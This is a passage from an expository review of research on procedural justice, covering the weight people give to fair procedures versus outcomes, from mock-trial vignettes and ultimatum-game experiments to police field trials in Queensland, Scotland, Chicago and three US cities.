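Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, first checked whether people think about criminal trials in this way. On average, the 61 students in the study agreed strongly that justice requires convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, but were neutral about letting some guilty people go free for lack of proof.

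Another 136 students read a newspaper story about a man tried for murdering a young couple during a burglary. Depending on the version, he was clearly guilty, clearly innocent, or possibly guilty. The detective either told the magistrate the truth when he applied for a search warrant or lied about his informer's record. The trial ended in a conviction or an acquittal.

Students' ratings of how fair the outcome was depended mostly on whether the verdict matched the man's guilt, which explained 41% of the variation. The procedure explained 3%. When students knew whether the man was guilty, the detective's honesty made no significant difference to these ratings. When they did not know, the average rating, on a scale from −4 to +4, was 1.04 after the honest investigation and −0.41 after the dishonest one, a difference that fell just short of significance (p = .06). With only about 11 students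 for each version of the story, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of procedure in the other conditions.

A lie about an informer may also be too minor a fault to matter much next to convicting an innocent man. Skitka and Houston therefore ran a second experiment, with 123 students, in which the defendant always died. Either a court convicted him and sentenced him to death after a proper trial, or a victim's father shot him on his way into the courthouse. Students who knew whether he was guilty thought his death was about as fair after a trial as after the shooting. Those who were unsure thought it was fairer after a trial (0.35) than after the shooting (−1.29).

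Fairness heuristic theory predicts this pattern, since people who already know what a defendant deserved don't need the trial as a clue. But they may still care about the trial, since someone can think that a murderer deserved to die and still object to the shooting. When Skitka and Houston asked about the procedure itself, students rated the trial as fairer than the shooting, and the difference did not depend significantly on what they knew about the man's guilt. Perhaps they valued the trial for its own sake or were thinking of other cases in which nobody knows who is guilty.

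### How far do moral convictions extend?

Later studies found similar effects in political disputes. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which some participants had a say in how to divide a donation to a charity. The charity's aims either matched or opposed participants' views on abortion. Participants thought it fairer to have a say than not to. But for those with strong moral convictions about abortion, only the charity's aims affected whether they thought the choice of charity was fair.

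Skitka and colleagues also describe a study of reactions to a 2006 US Supreme Court ruling that upheld states' power to legalise physician-assisted suicide. Compared with people's earlier opinions of the Court's legitimacy, the strength of their moral convictions better predicted whether they thought the ruling fair and accepted it. A study of the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage replicated the finding. In an experiment, participants were more likely to steal a pen from the researchers after reading about a legal decision that violated their moral convictions than one that agreed with them.

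People with such convictions don't seem to start out with a low opinion of authorities. Skitka (2002) found that having a moral mandate on abortion, civil rights or immigration was unrelated to how fair people thought political institutions were, as long as those institutions posed no obvious threat to their position.

Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler questioned in 2008 whether moral convictions override procedural fairness. Skitka and Mullen (2008) replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* that opinions of the procedure before a decision have little or no effect on whether people with strong convictions accept the decision or think the result fair. But they conceded that these earlier opinions sometimes predict how fair people later think the procedure was. The two sides are partly arguing about different ratings, since a conviction can determine someone's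 view of the result without erasing their view of the process.

MacCoun doubts that abstract values are stronger than litigants' feelings about the right verdict in their own cases, yet both winners and losers at trial respond to fair treatment. Knowing the right verdict did not make procedure irrelevant in the early simulated trials either. Defendants who knew they were innocent still judged a guilty verdict more favourably after some types of trial than after others.

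One difference is that those defendants went through the trial themselves, while Skitka and Houston's students read about a stranger's. A defendant learns something about his own standing from his trial, but a newspaper reader learns little about hers from reading about it. The stakes also differed, since a mock conviction in a laboratory is much less serious than an execution. No experiment seems to have varied both personal involvement and stakes to find out which matters.

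*Morality and Justice* (Skitka, Bauman and Mullen, 2016) offers a broader explanation, in which people's main concern may be material gain, their place in a group, or right and wrong, depending on the situation. Procedures and respectful treatment should matter most when people worry about their place in the group. Moral concerns should take over when people feel reasonably secure and something threatens a moral conviction. On this view, a hearing could matter a great deal to a driver disputing a fine and very little to an activist awaiting a ruling on abortion.

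Violating a person's identity may also weaken the effect of a fair procedure, as moral conviction does. *When do fair procedures not matter?* (Mayer, Greenbaum and colleagues, 2009) reports two studies, with 108 and 277 participants, in which having a say did not improve perceptions of either the procedure or the outcome when the outcome violated a central part of a person's identity. That is a stronger result than in the charity experiment, where having a say still made the process seem fairer.

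### Losing makes the procedure look worse

People who dislike a result also tend to think less of the procedure that produced it. In the Swedish experiments, getting the preferred decision significantly raised ratings of procedural fairness in 25 of 27 cases. Its average effect on these ratings was .23, about twice the .12 effect of the procedure itself.

In Skitka and Houston's first experiment, students thought a trial less fair when it acquitted a guilty man or convicted an innocent one. How much less fair is hard to tell because some of the published averages conflict. For the man whose guilt was in doubt, the average is −0.21 after each verdict but 0.79 overall. In the second experiment, whether the man was guilty explained 23% of the variation in ratings of the procedure, while whether he had a trial or was shot explained 9%.

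This influence can be rational. A wrong verdict is some evidence that a trial went badly, especially for a reader who knows few details of the trial. Losing a referendum on religious symbols, by contrast, gives a voter little reason to think the vote was unfair. Skitka and Houston suggest that people who dislike a result look for flaws in the procedure, but they did not test this directly.

People who lose may also doubt that the authority listened to them. Esaiasson and others combined a survey experiment with a case study of a real decision. They found that citizens rewarded politicians for listening and explaining if they believed the politicians had paid attention, but that people who had lost found this hard to believe. A city could therefore give every driver an equally careful hearing and still receive more complaints about the hearings from those who had to pay.

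Surveys that compare the influence of procedures and results can therefore understate the influence of results and overstate that of procedures. Among the travellers in Gothenburg, a favourable decision raised acceptance by a total of .397. Of this, .323 was direct, and .074 came from making the procedure seem fairer. The .074 is the decision's effect on perceived fairness (.196) multiplied by the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance (.378). An analyst who holds perceived fairness constant will credit the result with only .323. The analyst may also treat .378 as the benefit of a better procedure, although replacing experts with a referendum raised acceptance by only .097. Tyler's finding that results added nothing once he had accounted for defendants' fairness judgements is open to the same objection.

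### Why there is no general ranking

Across many studies, people who think a procedure is fair usually think the outcome is fair too. MacCoun cites a 2001 meta-analysis by Hauenstein, McGonigle and Flinder that found a correlation of .64 between the two judgements, which means they share about 41% of their variation (.64 squared). This overlap is too small to treat them as the same judgement, but large enough to make their separate effects hard to estimate. The correlation also doesn't show whether views of the procedure influence views of the outcome or the reverse.

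The comparison also depends on how researchers measure the result. A 2003 review by Skitka, Winquist and Hutchinson examined whether outcome fairness and outcome favourability are distinct. MacCoun reports that fair process effects were stronger in studies that measured favourability than in studies that measured outcome fairness, which suggests that the two are not interchangeable. Researchers who measure only favourability miss any reaction to whether the result was deserved, and may make procedure look more important relative to the outcome.

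Even with perfect measures, the ranking depends on how much each factor varies. Suppose that a cancelled fine and a careful hearing each add 2 points to a driver's rating of the officer, and that the two are unrelated. In one city, officers cancel half the fines and give nine in ten drivers a careful hearing. The variance each factor contributes is the square of its effect, multiplied by the share of drivers who have it and the share who don't:

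- Result: 2² × .5 × .5 = 1.00
- Procedure: 2² × .9 × .1 = 0.36

A researcher there would find that results explain almost three times as much of the variation as procedures. In another city, where officers cancel nine in ten fines but give only half of drivers a careful hearing, procedures would explain almost three times as much as results, even though each factor has the same effect on a driver in both cities. If fair process matters more to people who lose, the proportion of losers would also change the comparison.

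Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding how many people receive each procedure and result, but they still have to choose which procedures and results to compare. A referendum and a panel of experts differ much less than a trial and a shooting do. There is no common unit for comparing differences in procedure with differences in money or punishment.

Whether outcomes or procedures matter more also depends on which reaction researchers measure. Folger and Konovsky's factory survey linked fair raises to satisfaction with pay, and fair procedures to trust in supervisors. They describe earlier studies with a similar division. Tyler, Rasinski and McGraw found in 1985 that distributive justice explained almost twice as much of people's satisfaction with outcomes as procedural justice did. But in a 1987 survey of more than 2,000 US federal employees, Alexander and Ruderman found that procedural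 measures explained 21% of the variation in employees' evaluations of their supervisors, while distributive measures explained 3%. For trust in management, the figures were 11% and 5%.

Folger and Konovsky point out that one of the federal survey's supposedly procedural questions, whether an employee's last performance rating "was about what it ought to have been", is about the outcome. They used clearer measures in their own survey and still found the same division.

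Lind and Tyler explain the difference by the length of time people have in mind. Someone asked about a pay raise reacts to a single decision, while someone asked about an employer or a government thinks about a lasting relationship. Esaiasson and colleagues also allow that fair procedures may build trust in democratic authorities over the long term, even if they do little to make losers accept a particular policy. Their experiments could not test this because they measured reactions to one decision soon after it was made.

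## Will people give something up for a fair procedure?

In most of the studies described so far, people lost nothing by calling a procedure unfair. The travellers in Gothenburg were free to refuse an imagined decision, and the defendants in Evanston were free to criticise the judge. MacCoun, who defends this research, acknowledges the worry that in interviews "talk is cheap" and people may want to look like good sports. Economists therefore prefer to study choices in which people give something up. If a driver pays $10 for a hearing when she could have had the same ruling free, that is better evidence than a high mark on a questionnaire that she values the hearing.

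*Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) cites a 1986 study by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels the morning after a snowstorm. Frey and colleagues see this as a reaction to being exploited. But buyers also gain from low prices, so self-interest may explain some of the disapproval, and respondents didn't have to give anything up to express it.

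### Procedural utility

Frey and colleagues use the term "procedural utility" for the wellbeing that people get from the way decisions are made, apart from the material results. In one of their examples, members of a university department agree with a decision but resent it because nobody consulted them. Frey and colleagues trace procedural utility to three psychological needs: autonomy (directing one's own actions), relatedness (connection with other people and their respect), and competence (feeling capable and in control). Having a say in a decision could serve all three needs.

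This definition excludes material results, but it doesn't require people to value fair process for its own sake. In Frey and colleagues' account, procedures affect wellbeing because they give people information about themselves. If a driver enjoys a respectful hearing, that counts as procedural utility whether she enjoys it because it confirms her standing in the city or simply because she thinks officials ought to listen.

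An economist might object that the pleasure of being heard is just one more outcome. Frey and colleagues concede that anything people value can count as an outcome if the word is broad enough, but they point out that economists' models usually include only money and other material results. They also argue that a separate name can still be useful. Transaction costs are costs like any others, for example, but naming them helped economists explain things they had overlooked. Whether the new term is equally useful depends on whether procedures explain anything that material results do not.

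Frey and colleagues use "utility" to mean wellbeing, while economists usually infer it from what people choose. The two can differ. If Tyler, Huo and Lind are right that people underestimate how much their treatment will affect them, a driver might refuse to pay for a hearing that would have made her happier.

### Citizens and foreigners in Switzerland

Frey and Stutzer (2005), in *Beyond outcomes*, looked for procedural utility in Swiss politics. Swiss citizens can vote in referendums, with more extensive rights in some cantons than in others. Resident foreigners cannot vote, but they live under the same laws and use the same public services. If referendums improve people's lives only by producing better policies, citizens and foreigners should benefit equally from stronger voting rights. If citizens also value taking part, or having the right to, they should benefit more than foreigners.

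Suppose that citizens in cantons with strong rights rate their satisfaction with life 0.3 points higher than citizens elsewhere, and that foreigners in those cantons rate theirs 0.1 points higher than foreigners elsewhere. On this reasoning, 0.1 is the value of better policies and the other 0.2 is procedural utility. These figures are invented, but Frey and Stutzer did find a larger benefit for citizens and interpreted the extra benefit as procedural utility.

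The subtraction works only if the policies are equally good for both groups. Voters may choose policies that favour themselves, and some referendums concern the rights of foreigners, so part of the 0.2 could be an ordinary material benefit. The subtraction also fails to remove anything else that makes cantons with strong rights more pleasant mainly for citizens, as a close-knit community might. Foreigners also choose where to live, and the unhappiest may leave.

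Even if the gap is procedural, it could come from foreigners' frustration as well as citizens' satisfaction. Being excluded from voting may hurt more in a canton where citizens vote often. Because nobody in the study had to give up anything for voting rights, it can't show how much people would sacrifice to have them.

### What a choice has to hold fixed

A person's choice to give something up for a fairer procedure is good evidence that they value fairness itself, but only if the procedures differ in nothing else they want. Suppose a driver faces a $100 fine. She can have an officer rule on her written objection for free, or pay $10 for a hearing.

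| Procedure | Fee | Chance of paying the fine | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written objection | $0 | 60% | $60 |
| Hearing, if speaking improves her chances | $10 | 40% | $50 |
| Hearing, if speaking makes no difference | $10 | 60% | $70 |

If the driver thinks speaking will improve her chances, as in the second row, she should pay for the hearing even if she cares only about money, because it saves her $10 on average. A researcher who knew only that she had paid the fee would wrongly conclude that the hearing itself was worth at least $10 to her, when she might even dislike hearings. Paying the fee shows a preference for the procedure only in the third row. This depends on what she believes her odds are, even if she is wrong.

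Even when two procedures have the same average cost, people may prefer one because it is less risky. If another officer settled every contested fine for exactly $60, a cautious driver might choose him over the written objection to avoid the risk of paying $100. Her choice can also depend on what she believes about other people's intentions. If she thinks the city introduced written objections to avoid dealing with drivers, she may pay for a hearing to make its officials do some work. A researcher therefore has to equalise the payoffs, the odds, the risk and what each procedure suggests about other people's motives, and then check that participants believe these are equal.

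In an experiment by Sugden and Wang (2020), pairs of players drew cards and the higher card won, but one player could replace her card more often than the other. The players could then take lottery tickets from each other, destroying two of every three they took. Sugden and Wang treated this destruction as a sign of anger at unequal opportunities. In *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions*, Chlaß (2026) argues that the experiment did not separate anger about the procedure from anger about the odds, because extra replacements also improve a player's chance of winning. She adds that the ticket game usually gave the loser of the card game more options than the winner, so it was not a neutral way to measure anger.

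Sugden and Wang thought the extra cards changed the odds too little for players to notice. Chlaß replies that, in that case, the cards did not give anyone a real opportunity. That reply assumes that an option is an opportunity only if it changes the expected result. Players may resent a visibly lopsided rule without working out how much it changes their odds, but the experiment can't separate that resentment from a complaint about the odds.

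### The New Jersey hearings

Few researchers have been able to observe such choices outside a laboratory. A partial exception is the New Jersey programme mentioned earlier, which sent car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration. The state wanted to clear a backlog by replacing slow trials with short, informal hearings. But few of these cases had gone to trial before, and the programme did not change how many did. MacCoun reports that the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell by about half, and that cases took longer to finish.

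MacCoun, who helped evaluate the programme, describes the litigants as "voting with their feet" for something they could not get from a settlement. In surveys, plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

However, a settlement and a hearing differed in other ways. Arbitration was mandatory for eligible cases, so people who had not yet settled would have reached a hearing without asking for one. Some of them might have settled later under the old system. The arbitrator's award was also not binding, so a hearing was useful even to someone who cared only about money. A litigant could find out what a neutral person thought the claim was worth and reject the award if it was too low.

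The programme also gave people who refused a settlement a quick and cheap way to get a decision, where previously they faced a slow and expensive trial. More people should therefore have wanted a decision, whether they hoped to be heard or to get more money. Lawyers may also have influenced many of these choices, and a lawyer might want an arbitrator's figure to show a client who expects too much.

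The survey answers support MacCoun's interpretation, because someone who wanted only a valuation had little reason to put telling the story first. But they are still questionnaire answers, and the reason for studying what people give up was to get better evidence than questionnaires provide. The delays are not clear evidence of a sacrifice either, since litigants may not have known that a hearing would take longer than settling. A cleaner test would be to offer litigants a settlement worth as much as they expected to get from a binding hearing, and count how many still chose the hearing.

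### Fair and unfair lotteries

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set the odds exactly. Many of these experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the proposal, both get nothing, so a responder who turns down an unfair offer gives up real money.

Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, used games to compare fair results with fair procedures. In one game, the proposer chose between divisions that each favoured one player, and the researchers added either an equal split or an unbiased lottery as a further option. Patterns of acceptance and rejection were similar in both cases, so responders seem to have accepted a fair chance of the larger share as a substitute for an equal share. In another game, where a random draw chose the offer, responders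 accepted an unequal offer more readily when the draw was unbiased.

One explanation is that a lottery changes how people see the proposer. Sebald (2007), in *Procedural Concerns and Reciprocity*, imagines a man with one spare concert ticket and two friends who both want it. If he picks one, the other may feel slighted and start a quarrel, but a friend who loses a coin toss has less reason to blame him. This can hold even if the friend cares only about whether the man meant to disappoint him, and not about coin tosses as such. Sebald cites a 1995 experiment by Blount, in which responders rejected the same offer significantly less often when it came from chance or a neutral third party than from a player who stood to gain.

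Intentions can't so easily explain the difference between biased and unbiased draws, since chance picked the offer both times. But a biased draw also changes what people can expect to earn. Suppose the draw picks an offer that gives a responder either 1,800 units or 200. She can expect 1,000 if the draw is unbiased, but only 360 if it has a 90% chance of giving her 200. Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019) point out in *Purely procedural preferences* that people may prefer the unbiased draw because they expect to earn more from it.

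A responder who rejects 200 units from a biased draw but would have accepted them from a fair one cares about how the result arose. Expected utility theory cannot represent this preference if utility depends only on who ends up with what. However, she may care only about how likely each result was, so she may not value a hearing that leaves the odds unchanged.

Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2008), in *The Impact of (In)Equality of Opportunities on Wealth Distribution*, tested a difference in odds worth almost nothing. Participants played 20 rounds of an ultimatum game with £10 at stake and were paid for two rounds chosen at random. In the basic version, only one player in each pair could propose a split. In the other versions, both players wrote a proposal and a lottery selected one, with one player's proposal having a 1%, 20% or 50% chance of being chosen.

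A 1% chance of being the proposer was enough to make responders significantly more willing to accept an offer. Raising it to 20% or 50% generally had no further significant effect. If proposers keep about £6 of the £10, as they often do in such games, a 1% chance is worth only about 2p a round. Grimalda and colleagues concluded that players were responding mostly to the symbolic value of having an opportunity.

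The less favoured players may have been responding to something other than the 1% chance itself. They also got to write a proposal, which they could not do in the basic version, and this may have felt like having a say. Or making their own demands may have made them more tolerant of other people's. Whatever the reason, the favoured players kept significantly more of the money when the others had this token chance.

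### The price of a decision right

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people want to make decisions themselves. Participants could keep the right to choose a project or hand it over to another player, the agent. Whoever held the right also chose how much effort to put in. More effort cost more money but made success more likely. Participants stated the minimum effort they would require from the agent before giving up the right.

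At that minimum, a participant should be indifferent between deciding for herself and letting the agent decide. Each option amounts to a lottery, because effort determines the chance of success. The researchers later asked participants to value the same two lotteries with no decision right attached. Someone who cares only about payoffs should value them equally. If she instead values the lottery from keeping the right at $100 and the one from giving it up at $117, she must have demanded an extra $17 to give up the right. On average, Bartling and colleagues found a premium of about 17%, and a large majority of participants placed some value on the right itself.

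This method avoids several problems in the driver example. The same person values both lotteries, so her attitude to risk affects both figures. She also doesn't have to guess how hard the agent will work, since she sets the minimum herself.

Neri and Rommeswinkel later tested whether such a premium comes from valuing freedom of choice, power over others, or freedom from other people's interference, and attributed it to the last. The premium also seems to depend on the circumstances. In one experiment, teams that agreed easily valued the decision right much less than individuals did, often hardly at all, while teams that had trouble agreeing valued it very highly.

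The premium shows that people will pay for a feature of how a decision is made, but these participants were paying for decision control, which isn't necessarily fair. In some cases, the decision also affected someone else. A driver who wants a fair hearing is asking for something different, since she accepts that the officer will decide. If she could have the power to cancel her own fine, she might want it even though it would be unfair.

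### Different rules with the same result

Chlaß and colleagues tried to remove every difference in results between procedures. They recruited 352 students at the University of Jena in Germany and had them divide 200 units, worth €6, in pairs. The proposer could either split the money equally or keep only 20 units and give the responder 180. The responder's role depended on the game:

- In the dictator game, she could say whether she agreed, but this had no effect.
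- In the yes-no game, she accepted or rejected the proposal without knowing what it was.
- In the ultimatum game, she accepted or rejected it after seeing it.

As in an ordinary ultimatum game, a rejection in either of the last two games left both players with nothing. Each student made decisions for both roles in the ultimatum game and one of the others. The students then learned their role and said whether they preferred one game. By default, each game had a 50% chance of being used. Students could offer to pay 15 cents to guarantee the game they preferred, and a lottery decided which player in each pair could do so.

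The researchers also asked students what they expected the other player to do. They identified 140 who made the same choices in both games and seemed certain that the other player would too. These students expected an equal split and €3 whichever game they played. None of the economic theories that Chlaß and colleagues considered, including theories of altruism, inequality and reciprocity, gave these students a reason to prefer one game over the other.

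| Games compared | Students | Stated a preference | Would pay 15 cents | Stated no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator and ultimatum | 60 | 39 (65%) | 17 (28%) | 21 (35%) |
| Yes-no and ultimatum | 80 | 44 (55%) | 13 (16%) | 36 (45%) |
| Both comparisons | 140 | 83 (59%) | 30 (21%) | 57 (41%) |

More than half of the students preferred one procedure, although the procedure should not have affected their earnings. But 41% stated no preference, and 79% would not pay 15 cents, or 5% of the €3 they expected to earn, to get the procedure they wanted.

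Surprisingly, in the first comparison, 15 of the 17 students who would pay wanted the dictator game, which gives the responder no power. Students who preferred it often mentioned efficiency, and one advantage is that nobody can destroy the money by rejecting a proposal. Their preference was about procedure, but they chose one that Thibaut and Walker or Tyler would not call fair.

Some of these students may also have been less certain of acceptance than they seemed. The researchers measured their beliefs by paying them €3 for correctly guessing how many of four randomly chosen players would accept a proposal. "All four" is the best guess for anyone who thinks that at least 80% of players would accept, because four acceptances are then at least as likely as three. A proposer could therefore give this answer while believing that he had a 15% chance of losing his €3 in the ultimatum game, an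 average loss of 45 cents. He would play that game half the time by default, so avoiding it would save him 22.5 cents on average. Paying 15 cents to avoid it makes sense even if he cares only about money.

The second comparison has less of this problem because the responder can reject the proposal in both games. Of the 13 students who would pay, 11 wanted the yes-no game. It gives each player two options, whereas the ultimatum game gives the responder four plans, since she can respond differently to each proposal. The yes-no game is therefore more equal, though the responder doesn't know what she is accepting.

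Chlaß and colleagues also had students judge people's actions in two stories and rate arguments for and against those actions in a questionnaire. Students who relied more on arguments about equal rights were more likely to prefer one of these two games to leaving the matter to chance. This suggests that at least some of the preferences had an ethical basis, although the researchers found that a liking for simple rules also helped explain why responders chose the yes-no game.

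Only the responders' rights differed between the two games, so they had the most at stake, but just 3 of the 38 would pay, compared with 10 of the 42 proposers. It is hard to say how far this applies to a real hearing, because the games were abstract and no official listened to the students or treated them with respect. People in other studies valued being listened to and respected most.

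## Do the effects survive outside laboratories and imagined cases?

Police stops, court hearings and pay cuts, unlike the Jena games, involve people in authority who can treat others well or badly, and often much more is at stake. But in real life, fair treatment often comes with other things that could explain people's reactions.

### What each kind of study can establish

Suppose a city wants to know whether training its hearing officers to listen to drivers would make drivers trust the officers more and pay their fines sooner. It could ask people about an imagined hearing, stage hearings in a laboratory, or survey drivers who have had real hearings. It could also train some randomly chosen officers and compare the drivers whose cases they hear with those who go before untrained officers.

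| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette | Whether a described difference in treatment changes people's judgements | People may not know how they would react |
| Laboratory experience | Whether going through a different procedure changes people's reactions | Stakes are low, and people have no history with the authority |
| Survey of real cases | Whether perceived fairness goes with trust or compliance when the stakes are real | The cause could run either way, or lie elsewhere |
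| Randomised field trial | Whether a policy of treating people differently changes real reactions or behaviour | Officials may not carry out the policy, and many of the people they deal with may not answer questions |

Lind and colleagues have warned that people can respond differently to a procedure described to them than to one they experience. Tyler, Huo and Lind's work supports this, since people choosing a procedure gave little weight to how they would be treated, although treatment mattered more to them afterwards. Readers can also infer more from a description than its author intends, for example that a courteous officer is more competent. *The use of experimental vignettes in studying police procedural justice* (Nivette, Nägel and Stan, 2024) examined how far 20 studies of the police had allowed for such confounds.

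MacCoun argues that the variety of methods is a major strength of this research, because the methods have different weaknesses and their results mostly agree. He also reports that Cohen-Charash and Spector's meta-analysis of 190 studies first seemed to show significant differences between laboratory and field results, but that this was a statistical error. The correction removes one reason to doubt that laboratory findings apply in the field. It doesn't prove that fair treatment has equally large effects in both settings, because it is still unclear what causes the correlations in field surveys.

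### Pay cuts, tax audits and lawsuits

Jerald Greenberg studied theft in a real company three years before his laboratory experiment on it. His *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) followed workers at three manufacturing plants, two of which had their pay temporarily cut by 15%. Managers explained the reasons thoroughly and with evident regret at one of these two plants, but gave little explanation and showed little sympathy at the other. Greenberg measured theft by the stock that went missing without a known cause.

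Theft rose while pay was lower, but it rose less at the plant with the full explanation. This is some of the best evidence that treatment affects behaviour outside a laboratory, because the workers had lost real wages and the result does not depend on their own reports of how they felt.

The study was a quasi-experiment, however, with only one plant for each kind of treatment. It compared theft before, during and after the cut, so the results can't be explained by one plant always having had more thieves, but they could reflect a local event during those weeks, such as a quarrel with a foreman or a change in security. The explanation and the sympathy also came together, so the study can't show which of them mattered. Greenberg's 1993 experiment separated them, but its participants were students. The explanation may also have persuaded workers that the cut was unavoidable, in which case they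 were responding to what they learned about the company's finances as well as to how the company treated them.

Studies of tax audits and civil courts cover a wider range of people but provide weaker evidence about causes. MacCoun describes a 1997 study by Stalans and Lind in which taxpayers and their professional representatives both cared about dignified treatment during an audit, although the representatives were more sensitive to the result. In the New Jersey arbitration programme, both lawyers and clients gave more weight to the quality of treatment than to the money when they judged how fair a hearing was. Since experienced professionals also care about procedure, this concern is not just a mistake that inexperienced people make. But nobody assigned these people to better or worse treatment, so the surveys have the same problem as Tyler's.

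### The Queensland roadblocks

The first randomised field trial of fair treatment by the police took place at 60 roadblocks in Queensland, Australia, in 2009 and 2010. Officers there stop drivers at random and test their breath for alcohol. According to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, the usual test took less than 20 seconds and involved little conversation. At 30 roadblocks chosen at random, officers followed a longer script. They told drivers that the stop was random, explained why drink-driving worried the police, asked drivers for their ideas and thanked them at the end.

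Everyone still had to take the test, so the script changed how officers treated drivers without changing what the test could detect. Drivers received 21,000 questionnaires to post back and returned 2,762 (13.2%).

| Drivers who said the stop had changed their views | Scripted stop | Usual stop |
|---|---|---|
| On the police | 17.4% | 12.5% |
| On drinking and driving | 18% | 15% |

Drivers also thought the scripted stops were fairer. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports that satisfaction with the police was 0.18 standard deviations higher, a small effect, and that compliance was 0.07 higher.

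These results are less impressive than they first appear. As CrimeSolutions points out, the questions in the table covered whether drivers' views had changed but not in which direction, so some of the 17.4% may have come to think worse of the police. "Compliance" meant that drivers said they had done what the officer told them during the stop, not that they later obeyed the law.

About 87% of the questionnaires never came back. Mazerolle and colleagues found similar response rates in both groups, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have replied in each group. Contented drivers might be more likely to fill in the form after a pleasant conversation, and annoyed drivers after a brusque test.

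The statistical tests also seem to have treated every driver as a separate case, although the researchers randomised whole roadblocks. Drivers at one roadblock met the same few officers on the same night, so their answers probably resembled each other. Ignoring this makes small differences look more certain than they are, which matters most for the 0.07 difference.

### Why did the Scottish trial go wrong?

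MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat the Queensland trial during Police Scotland's Christmas road safety campaign of 2013–14. They matched the country's 20 road policing units in pairs and randomly chose which units would use the new approach. Officers in those units got a checklist of messages to convey during each stop and a leaflet to hand to drivers. The researchers surveyed drivers before and after the change.

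The researchers expected drivers' attitudes to improve, but some worsened. Drivers' trust in the officers who stopped them and satisfaction with how those officers behaved fell relative to drivers stopped by the other units. Their general trust in the police and their view of its legitimacy did not change significantly.

Traffic stops in Scotland were already very different from Queensland's. Scottish police are not allowed to test drivers' breath at random, so they stopped people for varied reasons, such as poor driving or a faulty vehicle. Before the trial, MacQueen and Bradford saw many officers already explaining the stop, reassuring drivers and adapting to each one. A script can easily improve on Queensland's 20-second test, which involved hardly any conversation, but a checklist could make officers who already talk to drivers sound less natural.

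The two researchers later went back to the officers to find out what had happened, and published the results in 2017. They found that poor communication had left officers unsure what the trial was for and what they had to do. Scotland had merged its eight regional forces only months before the trial, and some officers who felt their own organisation had treated them unfairly did not carry out the instructions properly. Their resentment may also have affected how they treated drivers.

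The Scottish result is weak evidence that fair treatment itself backfires, because the researchers randomised an instruction to treat drivers fairly, and drivers may not have received fairer treatment. But a police chief can also only give instructions, so the failure is still a warning about the policy of instructing officers to treat drivers fairly.

### Training officers in Chicago

Other trials have tested training officers instead of giving them a script. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes a course in Greater Manchester, England, that taught officers to use people's names, show empathy, say no in a positive way and be careful about using words like "obviously".

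The largest of these studies followed a programme in Chicago, where the police department trained its officers in batches over several years and gave each officer a random training date. Researchers could therefore compare officers who had taken the course with those still waiting for it. In 2020, Wood, Tyler and Papachristos reported large, statistically significant falls in complaints against officers and in their use of force.

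The economists Jonathan Roth and Pedro Sant'Anna then found that the original analysis had failed to account for the different sizes of the groups trained each month, which inflated the estimates. They worked with the original researchers on a correction, Wood, Tyler and colleagues (2021), *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force and complaints against officers"*. The correction reported suggestive evidence that training reduced the use of force, but no significant evidence that it reduced complaints.

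Roth and Sant'Anna (2022) later developed a more precise method in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* and applied it to 5,537 officers over six years. The table shows estimated changes as a percentage of pre-training levels, with 95% confidence intervals. A "sustained" complaint is one that investigators upheld.

| Outcome | Method used for the correction | More precise method |
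|---|---|---|
| Complaints | −16% (−33% to 1%) | −5% (−13% to 4%) |
| Sustained complaints | 2% (−75% to 79%) | −15% (−33% to 2%) |
| Use of force | −25% (−46% to −4%) | −18% (−32% to −3%) |

The more precise method makes a large fall in complaints unlikely. Force probably fell, but the reduction could be anywhere from trivial to about a third. The finding on force is also fragile, because some officers may have volunteered to train before their assigned date, especially near the end of the programme. When Roth and Sant'Anna left out officers who trained in the final year, the estimated effect on force was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

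A smaller trial in Seattle also pointed towards less force. *Democratic Policing and Officer Well-Being* reports that officers who took a course designed to "slow down" their thinking were less likely to end an incident with an arrest or force. These officers may also have received fewer complaints, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm it.

### Crime hot spots in three cities

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, sent observers to record how officers behave in ordinary encounters, which complaints and records of force don't show. Their trial covered 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They paired 28 officers with similar backgrounds and randomly chose one from each pair for a five-day course in fair treatment. The others had a half-day briefing on policing high-crime streets. Each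 group then patrolled 60 of the streets for nine months.

The observers, who did not know which officers had taken the course, watched 508 interactions with the public. The researchers also counted arrests and crimes and surveyed residents before and after. The first column of figures gives the difference between the two conditions, in standard deviations (SD) unless marked as a percentage.

| Outcome | Trained officers compared with others | p-value |
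|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment, as observers rated it | 0.39 SD higher | .001 |
| Disrespect, as observers rated it | 0.51 SD lower | .010 |
| Arrests | More than 60% lower | < .001 |
| Recorded crimes | 14% lower | .015 |
| Residents' belief that police harass people | 0.47 SD lower | .006 |
| Residents' belief that police use too much force | 0.34 SD lower | .032 |
| Residents' view of police fairness | 0.10 SD higher | .299 |
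| Legitimacy of police on the street | 0.11 SD lower | .268 |
| Legitimacy of police in the city | 0.11 SD higher | .276 |

The course changed how officers behaved. Residents saw less harassment and force, but they did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate. The evidence on force is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested only for an improvement. Testing for change in either direction would double the p-value to about .06, above the usual threshold of .05.

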